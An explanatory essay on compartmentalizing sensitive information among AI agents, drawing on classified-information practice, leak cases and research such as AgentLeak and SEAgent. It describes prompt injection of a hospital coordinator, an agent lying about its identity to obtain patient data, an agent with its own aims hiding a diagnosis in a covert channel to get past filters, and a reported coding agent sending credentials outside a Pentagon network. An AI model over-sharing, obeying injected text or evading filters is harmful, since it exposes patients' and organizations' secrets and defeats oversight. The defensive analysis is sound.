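# Compartmentalizing information among AI agents: what multilevel security practice teaches

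## Classified information, AI agents and the problem they share

Compartmentalization divides sensitive information so that each person or program holds only the part its work requires. Armies and intelligence services did this on paper long before they had computers. Since the late 1960s they have also needed multilevel security, which means handling information of several sensitivity levels in one system while giving each user only what they are authorized to see. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, now have a similar problem. They often work in teams and pass one another whatever the task seems to require. In both settings, the controls have to keep information from the wrong recipient while still letting the work get done, and these aims conflict.

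### Levels, clearances and compartments

*Executive Order 13526* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009), which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, sets the American rules for classified information. It defines three levels by the harm that releasing the information could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The official who classifies an item must be able to identify or describe that damage, and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about which level applies.

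A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see information up to a certain level. To get access under Obama's order, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which means someone in the executive branch has determined that they require the specific information for a lawful government task. An officer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarine noise, for example, doesn't need to know informants' names. A clearance outlasts any one job, but a need to know lasts only as long as the job requires the information.

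When a classification level and a need-to-know rule seem to give too little protection, officials can set up a compartment, a named subset of information that requires its own permission. The order provides for these as special access programs. Unless the President decides otherwise, only a few officials may create one, among them the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. They may do so only if a statute requires the program or they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its level will not protect it. Membership must stay "reasonably small", and the head of the agency reviews each program every year. The order also requires agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who qualify, and in an emergency that threatens life, agencies may disclose it to people who do not.

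The usual way to respect all this on computers is to run separate security domains. A security domain is a set of systems under one security policy. The American military, for example, keeps separate networks for unclassified work, Secret material and Top Secret intelligence. Anything that crosses between two domains should go through a guard, which is a device or program that inspects each item and passes, changes or blocks it.

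Early military computing relied almost entirely on separation. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), which remained Confidential until 1975, describes how installations put the whole machine in a protected place and ran jobs in batches, so that operators could erase or lock away one job's sensitive material before the next began. The report came from a task force that the Pentagon's research agency organized in 1967 and Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation chaired. Time-sharing ended the older practice by letting many people use one machine at once from distant terminals, and the task force expected these users to range from the uncleared to holders of the highest clearances. The operating system had to keep them apart, but operating systems were already too large to test under every set of conditions, and a rare combination of user actions might spill one person's data into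 another's program. The difficulty also grew with the users' freedom, since someone who can only run fixed queries is far easier to contain than someone who can write new programs. Formal rules for where information may flow inside such a machine followed within a few years.

### Agents and their contexts

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An LLM, or large language model, takes in text and produces more text. In an agent, some of that output is a request to use a tool, for instance to search a database or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, then the model runs again. This repeats until the task is finished. *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes vendors who use the word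 more loosely, for anything from chat assistants to systems that act for long periods without supervision. It also notes that governments and militaries are already trying such systems in logistics and intelligence analysis.

A model's context is all the text it has available when it produces its next output, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, earlier messages and the results of tool calls. The model processes this text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its design lets every token affect every other, so no part of the context is sealed off from the rest. A developer can write "do not reveal the diagnosis" beside the diagnosis, but both are text of the same kind, and the instruction does not put the diagnosis out of the model's reach. To protect secrets, it is safest to treat an agent, with its context, memory and tools, as a single security domain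 and to assume that whatever goes in may come out.

For larger tasks, a coordinator agent often splits the work among other agents, each of which starts with a clean context. In the pattern that Anthropic recommends, a sub-agent may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. The purpose is accuracy, because models recall details less reliably as their contexts grow, but the result resembles a compartmented office. The sub-agent starts with only what the coordinator has written to it, plus whatever its own tools and memory can reach, so the information available to it depends largely on how much the coordinator writes.

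### A hospital with four agents

Suppose a hospital's coordinator agent has to arrange a procedure for a patient at an outside clinic. It holds the patient's name, phone number, diagnosis and account number, and it deals with three other agents.

| Agent | What it needs | What it should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling agent (hospital) | Name, free times | Phone number, diagnosis, account number |
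| Billing agent (hospital) | Account number, procedure code | Name, phone number, diagnosis |
| Outside clinic's agent | The appointment | Name, phone number, diagnosis, account number |

None of the three needs the phone number or the diagnosis, so an ideal coordinator would pass on neither. The clinic has to recognize the patient on arrival, but it can use a reference number for that. In the prototype of *Distributed Agent Reasoning Across Independent Systems With Strict Data Locality* (2025), a clinic's agent refers to a patient by a token when it writes to an insurer's agent. It computes the token from the patient's number with a secret key and never sends the number itself. The billing agent can still infer something about the diagnosis, because a procedure code for a joint injection narrows it down.

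The set-up is close to what engineers propose and test. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes a hospital system with separate agents for scheduling and for checking bills. *Maris* (2025) examines a patient-outreach system in which only the agent that contacts patients should receive names and phone numbers, but the agent that sets the medical criteria also receives them by default. Real records are also much larger than four items. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) contains 1,000 test scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, including a follow-up appointment that involves the billing department. The median scenario has 29 sensitive fields, and the task requires three of them.

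Information can leave an agent by more routes than its final answer. El Yagoubi and colleagues count seven:

- the answer to the user
- messages between agents
- what an agent puts into a tool
- what the tool returns
- shared memory
- logs
- files

In the hospital, the diagnosis might appear in the coordinator's message to the billing agent, a note the coordinator saves for later, a query to the clinic's booking system, or the log entry that records the query. Organizations tend to check the answer and neglect these other channels. In one healthcare workflow that the three researchers audited, a scheduling agent returned a confirmation that disclosed nothing private, but its message to a second agent contained the patient's complete medical record. Common software for building agent teams does little to prevent this. In MetaGPT, one of the packages they reviewed, every agent can see every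 other agent's messages.

The need-to-know principle covers a message from one hospital agent to another, even if no outsider reads it. The billing agent is like a cleared colleague who has no use for the file, and each extra copy is one more that an intruder or a careless reader of logs can get at. It may not count as a leak, though, and El Yagoubi and colleagues separate confidentiality, which concerns outsiders, from data minimization, which limits sharing even among trusted insiders. They offer their counts as a proxy for possible harm. European and American privacy law also limits internal sharing to what is necessary.

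### Three causes of a leak

Ware's task force separated accidental disclosure from deliberate penetration. AI agents require a finer division, because the coordinator might send a diagnosis to the billing agent through carelessness, because it was hijacked, or on purpose. The diagnosis looks the same in the billing agent's inbox in each case, but a defence that works against one cause may do nothing against another.

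Agents can leak information through carelessness, without any attacker. For example, the coordinator asks the billing agent to charge an account and pastes in the whole record. *AgentCrypt* (2025) describes an agent that should forward one symptom to a specialist's agent but includes the entire medical history, and another that turns down a meeting time by naming the doctor its principal is seeing. People do this constantly too. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, distinguishes negligent staff, who generally know the rules but ignore them, from staff who make honest mistakes. An agent that over-shares against its written instructions resembles the negligent staff, and one that over-shares without any instructions resembles those who make honest mistakes. The remedy is to give the agent less information, or to filter out what the recipient doesn't need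 before its messages are sent. Even an imperfect filter helps, because nobody is trying to get round it.

A hijacked agent leaks because an outsider has steered it, usually through prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Its author, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model has no inherent way to tell instructions from data because it only predicts the next token. In the hospital, the clinic's confirmation might contain a hidden request for the full patient record "for verification", and the coordinator might comply.

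The human counterpart is the employee who falls for a phishing email, which INSA, an American association for intelligence and national security professionals, lists among unintentional insider threats. A plain lie can also be enough. In a test dialogue in *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), one AI agent falsely claims to be an insurance agent and gives a patient's name and policy number, and the other tells it about her rheumatoid arthritis and joint injection. A clerk on the telephone might make the same mistake, but a hospital can train clerks to call back. David C doubts that there is a comparable remedy for models, which he considers "inherently confusable", and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do, which puts the defence outside the model. If he is right, filters are also less dependable, because an attacker can keep rephrasing until something gets through.

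The third cause is an agent that deliberately passes information on because doing so serves some goal. The human counterpart is a spy or fraudster with a valid badge. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from the American standards institute NIST, includes among the risks models that harm security without any hostile input, for instance by pursuing objectives their developers did not intend. It discusses this risk in general terms and describes no incident. *AgentLeak*, by El Yagoubi and colleagues, includes test scenarios in which attackers take control of an agent's role, but none in which an agent has aims of its own, so it bears much more on the first two causes. An agent with such aims can word its messages to get past a filter, or use a covert channel, a way of passing information through something that was never meant to carry messages. For example,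 the coordinator could encode a diagnosis in the order in which it lists a patient's free times. The dependable measures against this kind of agent are to keep the secret out of its context or to leave it very few ways to communicate.

### Where agents differ from cleared staff

Classified practice relies partly on fear of punishment. Under Obama's order, everyone with access to classified information is trained on the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for failing to protect it, and an employee who discloses it even through negligence can lose pay, access or the job. Prosecution cannot deter an AI agent, which has no salary or liberty to lose, although the hospital may be taken to court over a leak. Testing a model before it handles records is the closest equivalent to vetting, but it gives less assurance than it may seem to. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*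 (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a model never to do something only makes the act improbable, and that an attacker can look for the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate gatekeeper gets wrong.

The other difference makes agents easier to compartmentalize than people. An operator can wipe an agent's context after each task, much as the batch operators of the 1960s cleared the machine between jobs, but an analyst who reads the wrong file cannot unread it. Wiping also discards useful knowledge. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine an agent that comments on an entry in a programmers' issue tracker and then has to summarize the same entry. Resetting its context between the two tasks is secure, but the agent loses what it had learned. A wipe also clears only the context. It leaves messages already sent, as well as the notes and memory files that engineers give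 agents so that their knowledge survives a reset. If the coordinator has saved a patient's diagnosis in shared memory, the billing agent may still find it there the next morning, even if the hospital clears that agent's context after every patient.

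## Need-to-know: limiting what each person or agent is given

A billing agent that never receives a diagnosis cannot disclose it, whether through carelessness, hijacking or aims of its own. Under the need-to-know principle, each person or agent receives only the information needed for their task. Someone has to judge what each task requires, and that judgment has to be enforced, and organizations that handle classified information have had trouble with both.

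### Who decides and who checks

Under American rules, whoever holds the information decides whether someone else needs to know it. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), an inquiry into a leak by an airman, cites a 1995 executive order for this rule. So if a colleague asks an analyst for a file, the analyst should check the colleague's clearance and then ask what the file is for.

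Officials decide in advance whom to admit to a compartment and keep a list of those people. An analyst can then turn away anyone who isn't on the list without arguing with a senior or persistent colleague. But the list only shows who may enter the compartment, and a member may not need most of the information in it.

A computer system can record who opened or printed a document, and security staff can later audit those records for reading that doesn't fit the reader's job. The Air Force's Counter-Insider Threat Hub should combine such records with reports from commanders, personnel offices, law enforcement and medical staff. It depends on units to report their suspicions.

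These arrangements suit paper because a document in a safe reaches a new reader only if someone hands it over, and that person can ask why the reader wants it. On a network, readers fetch documents themselves, with no holder there to ask. The inspector general concluded that the 1995 approach "has become insufficient" now that so much classified information is digital. A broader version of the rule, which applies to Top Secret compartmented intelligence, also binds readers, who may acquire only what is essential to their assigned duties. However, only a few security standards include this version, and it relies on curious people to restrain themselves.

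### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Chelsea Manning, an Army private who worked in intelligence support in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to the publisher WikiLeaks in 2010. Some of the diplomatic cables concerned countries with no part in the Iraq war, and at a Senate hearing in 2011 Senator Susan Collins asked how Manning could have read them. According to Computerwoche's *Senators question how WikiLeaks breach happened*, the Pentagon had asked several years earlier for State Department documents to be put on SIPRNet, its network for Secret material, as a resource for military staff. A witness at Manning's trial described the aim as "information for the war fighter", Courthouse News Service reported. A former State Department official told The Washington Times (2010) that the cable system let embassies read one another's reports "even though they weren't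 on the initial distribution". The sender's distribution list, which had enforced need-to-know for paper cables, no longer determined who could read a cable.

Manning apparently did not need to break into the State Department's cables database. HuffPost reported that a department manager testified that investigators had found no sign of tools to defeat its protections, although prosecutors maintained that Manning had sought help cracking a password to browse anonymously. The military had deliberately given broad access. Computerwoche reported that a defense official told senators the priority in Iraq was "speed and agility", and that the military had accepted the risk so that Manning and many others could work at that pace. After the leak, the Pentagon disabled copying to removable media on most of its computers in combat zones, leaving it enabled on about 12% for operational reasons. This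 made documents harder to carry away but did not limit what analysts could read.

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, took an estimated 1.5 million documents, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016). The number is still in dispute. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) recounts how Snowden and other critics rejected the committee's conclusions, though much of the disagreement concerns his motives. Even a small fraction of 1.5 million documents would be more than one contractor's assignment could plausibly require.

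The inquiry into Jack Teixeira shows most fully how need-to-know breaks down from day to day. Teixeira maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence wing in Massachusetts. He had an account on JWICS, the network for Top Secret compartmented intelligence, to do this work, but it also let him read the intelligence stored there. From about February 2022 he posted classified information to a chat group on the social platform Discord, first as retyped paragraphs and later as photographs of documents. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

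The Air Force Inspector General found that many people in the wing confused access to a system with a need to know what was on it, believing that a clearance and a login entitled a user to examine anything on JWICS. A technician needs the login to keep the network running but doesn't need the intelligence. The wing added to this confusion by encouraging its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings, under the slogan "know your why", so that they would see the point of their work. The inspector general judged the briefings improper, partly because they made it awkward to question anyone's need to know.

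Colleagues noticed Teixeira's reading four times. In the summer of 2022 someone saw him viewing intelligence sites. In September a colleague saw him copying something from an intelligence product onto a sticky note. He was ordered to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had shredded it. In October he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that others wondered where he got his information, and his superiors told him to stop his "deep dives". In January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again. The unit recorded three of the incidents in memos, but told security officials nothing until after the fourth, and then gave them a much reduced version of events. His user account stayed active throughout. At night he worked on a three-person crew whose main duties were to watch the ventilation and answer the phones, and nothing monitored what the crew printed.

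The inspector general believed that a prompt report might have shortened the disclosures by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from a staff sergeant to a colonel, according to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023). Better supervision would have helped, but Teixeira's supervisors had applied need-to-know only as an order. They told him to "cease all research where he did not have a need to know", but the network still gave him every page he requested.

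### The harm of sharing too little

There was a serious argument for wide access. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001, concluded in 2004 that American agencies had held pieces of the plot without putting them together. It criticized a need-to-know culture in which officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little, and it called for a culture of "need to share". Senator Joe Lieberman repeated the point at the hearing on Manning's leak, in answer to critics who wanted agencies to share less. Computerwoche reported that he said the problem had continued and mentioned the 2009 shootings at the Army base of Fort Hood. The FBI had already had information linking the suspect, an Army major, to radical Islam.

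A stricter holder probably could not avoid this, because an analyst cannot ask for a file without knowing that it exists, and the person who holds the file may not know why someone else would need it. Overclassification makes this worse by putting harmless material behind the same rules.

A coordinator agent has the same problem when it decides what to leave out. Suppose the hospital's patient takes a blood thinner and has to stop taking it several days before the procedure. If the coordinator gives the scheduling agent only what it seems to need, a name and some free times, the agent may book the procedure for tomorrow. A developer who has seen this happen a few times will be tempted to send every agent the whole record.

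### What agents pass on by default

Common software for building agent teams tends to share information widely. El Yagoubi and colleagues reviewed several packages for *AgentLeak* and found that agents in CrewAI pass one another the full context of a task, and that any step of an AutoGPT run can read anything in the run's memory. LangChain has no default mechanism to remove sensitive data from messages or restrict access to memory. The designers of these packages focused on coordination and gave little attention to privacy between agents.

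Each of the benchmark's 1,000 scenarios contains a task, a "vault" of sensitive fields and a short list of the fields that the task requires. Two specialists in the relevant area, such as a compliance officer in healthcare or a lawyer in legal work, rated every field on a four-point scale from "definitely not required" to "definitely required". A field went on the list only if both rated it at least "probably required". Half of the scenarios involve no attack, and the rest contain hostile material or a compromised component.

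The researchers ran the scenarios between October 2025 and January 2026 on five models, all from 2024. After discarding 21 faulty runs, they had 4,979 traces, or records of everything that happened in a run. Each trace covers the same task twice, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and one worker. A leak occurs when a vault field that the task doesn't require matches the content of a channel with a similarity score above 0.72. Software first searched for planted markers and recognizable formats such as card numbers. A smaller language model then looked for paraphrases, so "is being treated for diabetes" could count as a disclosure of the diagnosis code.

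Sensitive fields leaked into messages between agents in 68.8% of traces, but into the final output in only 27.2%. They leaked into shared memory in 46.7%, always in traces where they also leaked into a message or the output. The last column of the table gives the share of traces with a leak in a message or shared memory but none in the output.

| Model | Final output | Messages between agents | Leak inside, clean output |
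|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

An organization that checked only final outputs would therefore have missed a violation in 41.7% of all traces. Since 68.9% of traces leaked somewhere, that is about three in five of the traces that leaked. The paper's abstract understates the problem by giving the figure as 41.7% of violations. The rate was highest in healthcare, where 62.4% of traces leaked internally but had a clean output.

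Teams leaked less often than single agents in the final output, where single agents leaked in 43.2% of traces. The researchers suspect that the more structured instructions in the team version may partly explain the difference, and they leave a proper comparison to later work. How a team's structure changes who receives data is a separate question from what its messages contain by default.

A smaller test, with 100 scenarios per model, measured what agents typed into outside tools. Depending on the model, they included sensitive data that the task didn't require in 62% to 86% of scenarios. In the hospital example, this would be the coordinator pasting the diagnosis into the clinic's booking form, which would send it outside the hospital.

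### How much the figures can bear

*AgentLeak* counts any unneeded field that one agent sends another as a leak, even if both run on the same hospital's servers and nobody else ever sees the message. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that it mainly measures policy breaches, so the 68.8% is a rate of over-sharing. A comparable figure for Teixeira's wing would be the share of days on which someone opened a document without needing it. That would be useful to know, but it would not show how many people were spies.

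The measure is also all-or-nothing. A median scenario has 26 fields that the task doesn't require, and a trace fails if even one of them gets through, so a coordinator that reveals a phone number scores the same as one that forwards the entire record. The paper is inconsistent about what agents may tell each other. Its formal definition exempts the fields that the task requires, but a table of terms lists everything in the vault as unauthorized between agents. If the scoring followed the stricter version, some of the "leaks" were messages the worker needed to do its job.

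The figures on paraphrase should also be read with caution, because they evidently rest on a small part of the data. The researchers report that 82% of leaks were paraphrases that no search for fixed patterns would catch, but their counts add up to only 226 leaks, while roughly 3,400 traces leaked. The finding may well be right, since models rephrase constantly.

In a separate sample of attack-free runs on CrewAI, AutoGPT, LangChain and MetaGPT, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of cases, compared with 68.8% in the main experiment. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to the attacks in the main experiment, but messages there leaked about as often without any attack (69.3% of traces) as with weak attacks (70.6%) or strong ones (66.3%). Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs, perhaps the tasks or the way each package words its messages, and the paper doesn't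 identify it. The true rate for an ordinary deployment could be close to the rate in either set.

The same breakdown weakens the paper's claim that attacks succeed 79.9% of the time. An attack counts as successful if any sensitive field leaks through any channel during an attacked run, and most runs leak even without an attack. The experiment mostly measured carelessness, which is fairly good news for defenders because even an imperfect filter helps against it.

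The researchers attribute the weakness more to the architecture than to any particular model. This is supported by the fact that all five models leaked more between agents than in their outputs. But with the same architecture and tasks, the leak rate ranged from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large, so the choice of model evidently matters a great deal. Much more capable models have since replaced all five, and these results don't show whether the newer models leak less.

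### Telling an agent and stopping it

The easiest way to impose need-to-know on an agent is to write it into the instructions. On a set of attack-free scenarios that El Yagoubi and colleagues selected to test defences, a prompt about privacy reduced leaks in the final output from 48% to 19%, but leaks in messages between agents fell only from 31% to 29%. The agents still shared private data with each other, much as members of Teixeira's wing trusted their coworkers without verifying their need to know. A program that removed private data from the final output cut leaks there to 1%, but had no effect on leaks in the messages because it didn't process them.

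The researchers then built an interceptor, a program that sits between the agents and masks every sensitive field the recipient isn't supposed to have. It does the same for anything an agent writes to shared memory. They tested it with CrewAI and LangChain on 120 scenarios, 30 from each domain. Internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The agents completed 73.9% of their tasks, down from 78.6%, and most of the extra failures came in scenarios where one agent legitimately needed another's data.

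This is the most encouraging result in the paper, and it suggests that over-sharing is mostly unnecessary. Many hospitals would accept a loss of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.2). However, the trial started from a leak rate of 31.5%, and it is unknown whether the interceptor would do as well in conditions like those of the main experiment. The interceptor also worked from the benchmark's lists of permitted fields, which pairs of experts had drawn up for each scenario, and no hospital has such lists.

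Those lists are the need-to-know decision, and the interceptor only enforced it. When the researchers blocked all sharing of sensitive data between agents in 50 other scenarios, task success fell to between 35% and 65%. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that it is valuable to know which three of the 29 fields to let through. Someone would have had to foresee that the scheduling agent needed to know the patient was on a blood thinner.

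### Access rules by attribute and by task

An operator can also limit what an agent is able to fetch or do. Computer scientists call this least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its work requires. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the principle exact for agents by defining a privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set of actions that fulfils the user's request. An action may be a tool call or a message to another agent, and its contents count as part of it. By this definition, the coordinator escalates its privileges when it sends the billing agent a phone number, even if nobody has attacked it.

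Ji and colleagues concede that only an oracle could supply T and that a real system often cannot know it in advance. One response is to have a language model read each request and plan which tools the request will need. IsolateGPT, an earlier system, does this and treats calls outside the plan as suspect. The rules can then follow the task closely, but an attacker who misleads the planner also changes the rules.

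SEAgent, the system that Ji and colleagues built, uses fixed attributes instead. The operator labels each agent, tool and database with security-relevant properties and writes policies about which paths between them are allowed. Ordinary software records every call and message in a graph, compares the path with the policies, and then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. No model takes part in this decision, so persuasive wording can't change it. A hospital might label its records database "clinical" and its billing agent "finance", and forbid any path from the database to the agent. Because the software follows paths across several agents, it could also catch a coordinator that reads a record and then writes to the billing agent.

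SEAgent reduced the success rate of attacks from existing collections to 0%. The attacks included instructions hidden in tool results and databases, untrusted agents, and "confused deputy" attacks, in which a party with few permissions gets a more powerful agent to act for it. Agents under SEAgent completed about as many tasks as unprotected ones, while IsolateGPT lost up to 34% of task success and wrongly blocked up to 20% of legitimate work on tasks that required several tools. Two other designs, Progent and Conseca, also enforce their policies deterministically. Ji and colleagues object that most such designs address simple prompt injection and one tool call at a time, so they don't account for what happens across a team or a long conversation.

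Ji and colleagues assume that agents stay within their privileges unless hostile input prompts them to do otherwise. Most of the over-sharing in *AgentLeak*, however, occurred without hostile input. SEAgent might stop some of it if a policy happened to forbid the path the data took, but its 0% result against attacks isn't evidence that it would.

Attributes also enforce need-to-know only partially. A rule that lets finance agents read billing records gives the billing agent access to every patient's billing record, including those of patients it isn't dealing with today. In classified terms, this is closer to a clearance. To enforce need-to-know, the operator also has to limit access by task, for example by issuing the agent a permission for one patient's account that expires once the agent has sent the bill. This is easy for routine work such as billing, but much harder for an open request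 such as "find out why this patient keeps missing appointments", where the agent discovers what it needs as it goes along.

### An agent with a person's login

These rules have no effect if an agent logs in as someone else. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a *WIRED* report by Vittoria Elliott from October 29, 2026. According to Elliott's sources, an Accenture contractor connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a sensitive Pentagon system and gave the agent the contractor's own login. The agent ran on the network for two months, writing code and setting up cloud servers. It appears to have sent login credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website with a flaw that could let hackers steer coding agents.

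Accenture denies wrongdoing. It told *WIRED* that a thorough and independent investigation had found the allegations without merit, but did not say who had investigated. The Defense Department would not discuss the status of its systems. The system in question held controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but below Confidential, and ran on a network connected to the internet, so the case is less serious than a leak from JWICS would be.

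If the sources are right, the contractor's login gave the agent administrative access and a way around the normal controls. The contractor may have needed all of that access over a year's work, but the agent needed only a small part of it for one job. A system that identifies users by their logins cannot tell the two apart, and its audit records would attribute the agent's actions to the contractor. Teixeira's account also gave him more access than his job required, but he had to find the documents, print them and take them home. An agent can read and send data continuously, and a line of text on a web page may cause it to do so. If the agent had had its own account with permissions for only that job, it might still have visited the same website, but it would have had much less to send.

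## Labels on information and the rules for where it may flow

Permissions control who can open a record, but not what happens to its contents afterwards. The hospital's coordinator is allowed to read the diagnosis, and its permissions don't then stop it from including the diagnosis in its next message. Military computing dealt with this by attaching a machine-readable label to the information itself, showing who may read it or how far to trust it. Anything people or programs derive from the information carries the label too, so a fairly simple program can check each transfer without understanding the text.

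### The Bell–LaPadula rules

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula set out the standard rules in 1973. Anderson (2008), in *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, traces them to the US Air Force's worries about time-sharing machines and to fear of Trojan horses, which are useful-looking programs with hidden instructions. An uncleared programmer could leave one where an administrator with a Secret clearance would run it. The program would then have the administrator's access and could copy Secret files to where the programmer could read them. The Pentagon's worldwide command and control system turned out to be vulnerable to such programs, which effectively restricted its use to people with Top Secret clearances.

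In this model a label is a pair (L, C), where L is a level and C is a set of compartments, possibly empty. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its set contains all of the other's compartments:

(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

For example, (Top Secret, {Crypto, Daffodil}) dominates (Secret, {Crypto}), but (Top Secret, {Daffodil}) does not, because its set lacks Crypto. Neither (Top Secret, {Daffodil}) nor (Secret, {Crypto}) dominates the other, so information may not flow between them in either direction.

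Every file has a label, and so does every running program, which can rise no higher than its user's clearance. Two rules connect them:

- **No reading up** (the simple security property). A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's.
- **No writing down** (the *-property, pronounced "star property"). A program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's.

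The first rule, against reading above one's clearance, is the ordinary clearance rule. Bell and LaPadula added the second, against writing to a lower level. Under it, a Trojan horse that an administrator runs at Secret can read Secret files but can't copy what it finds into an Unclassified file. The rule also hinders honest users, since an officer working at Secret has to start a new session at the lower level to save an Unclassified lunch invitation.

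Users can't waive either rule, and neither depends on anyone's motives. Anderson notes that the model assumes there will be malicious and buggy programs, that most staff are careless, and that some are dishonest. This makes the model attractive for AI agents, because the same check would apply to a coordinator that was careless, hijacked or pursuing its own aims.

### Combining labels

Programs rarely just copy files; they merge, summarize and calculate, so the results need labels too. In Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model, data made from x and y carries the join of their labels, written label(x) ⊔ label(y). The join is the lowest label that dominates both. The model works with any set of labels that has an ordering like dominance, provided that every two labels have a join.

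The join of two labels has the higher of their levels and all the compartments from both. A report that draws on a (Secret, {Crypto}) file and a (Top Secret, {Daffodil}) file is therefore labeled (Top Secret, {Crypto, Daffodil}), and its readers need Top Secret clearance and access to both compartments.

A label can also simply list the permitted readers. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of a document x that A, B and C may read and a document y that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read something made from both, because only they could have seen both originals:

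{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A shorter list is a higher label, so each join keeps the list the same or shortens it. In the hospital, the lists might look like this:

| Item | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Patient's name | Coordinator, scheduling agent |
| Account number | Coordinator, billing agent |
| Appointment time | Coordinator, scheduling agent, clinic's agent |
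| Diagnosis | Coordinator |

A message containing the name and the appointment time may go to the scheduling agent but not to the clinic. If a message contains the name and the account number, only the coordinator may read it, which is correct because neither of the other hospital agents should have both. The software can determine this without a definition of an account number, but someone still has to write the lists of permitted readers, which requires the same need-to-know decisions as before.

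### Integrity labels

Confidentiality labels can't prevent the clinic's confirmation from hijacking the coordinator, because reading an outsider's message reveals no secret. In 1975 Ken Biba proposed rules for integrity, which concerns who may have altered information. They reverse the Bell–LaPadula rules, so a program may not read data of lower integrity than its own or write to data of higher integrity. Anderson illustrates them with a heart monitor whose ordinary users can read the calibration data but can't change it. A milder version, the low water mark, lets a program read anything but lowers its integrity to that of the lowest-integrity data it has read. Under LOMAC, a Linux extension that worked this way, a program that had received network traffic could no longer change the system's password file, even if an attack hidden in the traffic had taken the program over. If the only labels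 are "trusted" and "untrusted", the join is untrusted whenever either input is. Agents need integrity labels to keep outsiders from steering them into harmful actions, and confidentiality labels to limit what they disclose, regardless of who is steering them.

### Label creep and the programs above the rules

Fixed labels are awkward because a user who will need one Top Secret file in the afternoon has to work at Top Secret all day. Many systems instead used a high water mark, where a program starts with a low label that rises when it reads more sensitive data. The first multilevel policy on a computer, written in 1967–68 for the ADEPT-50 system, used a high water mark.

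Anderson gives the example of a program that has read files marked Secret and Crypto. Everything it creates from then on is labeled at least Secret Crypto, including temporary copies of unrelated files. If it then opens a Top Secret Daffodil file, its later output becomes Top Secret Crypto Daffodil, and it can no longer write to its own earlier temporary files. Most software has to be rewritten to handle losing access to files partway through a job. The rules never lower the label again. As data are combined, labels therefore tend to become more and more restrictive until little can be released, a problem called label creep.

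American intelligence analysts faced the problem on machines called Compartmented Mode Workstations, which let them read Top Secret material in one window and write a Secret report in another. The original plan was for labels to float upward with the information. Anderson says this was ultimately unsuccessful because labels rose too far and too fast if the system tracked them correctly, and some leaks got through if they rose more slowly. The resulting products were better at keeping windows separate than at sharing information between them. He warns that a designer who isn't careful enough can easily end up with everything in the highest compartment, or with thousands of small compartments that can't communicate.

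Labels on paper documents also creep upward. When an unclassified American document went to Britain, it automatically became Restricted, a level the United States had abolished, and on its return it became Confidential, although nobody had judged it to be sensitive. Joining the labels of the parts can also give the whole the wrong label. An inertial navigation system in a military store might be Confidential although it contained a Secret gyro platform. A computer that joined the labels of the parts would have made the whole system Secret.

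The usual remedy was to exempt some programs from the rules. An analyst who edits a Top Secret document down to a Secret one has to write down, which the second rule forbids, so the system gives her a word processor that is allowed to break the rule. Such a program is called a trusted subject. "Trusted" here means that the program can violate the policy, whether or not it deserves trust. Anderson says that most real applications need something of the kind, and that the Bell–LaPadula model does not cover how to protect it. Biba's rules also needed exceptions. Under LOMAC, routine jobs such as logging needed trusted code, and in Windows Vista's integrity scheme, Microsoft dropped the ban on reading less trustworthy data.

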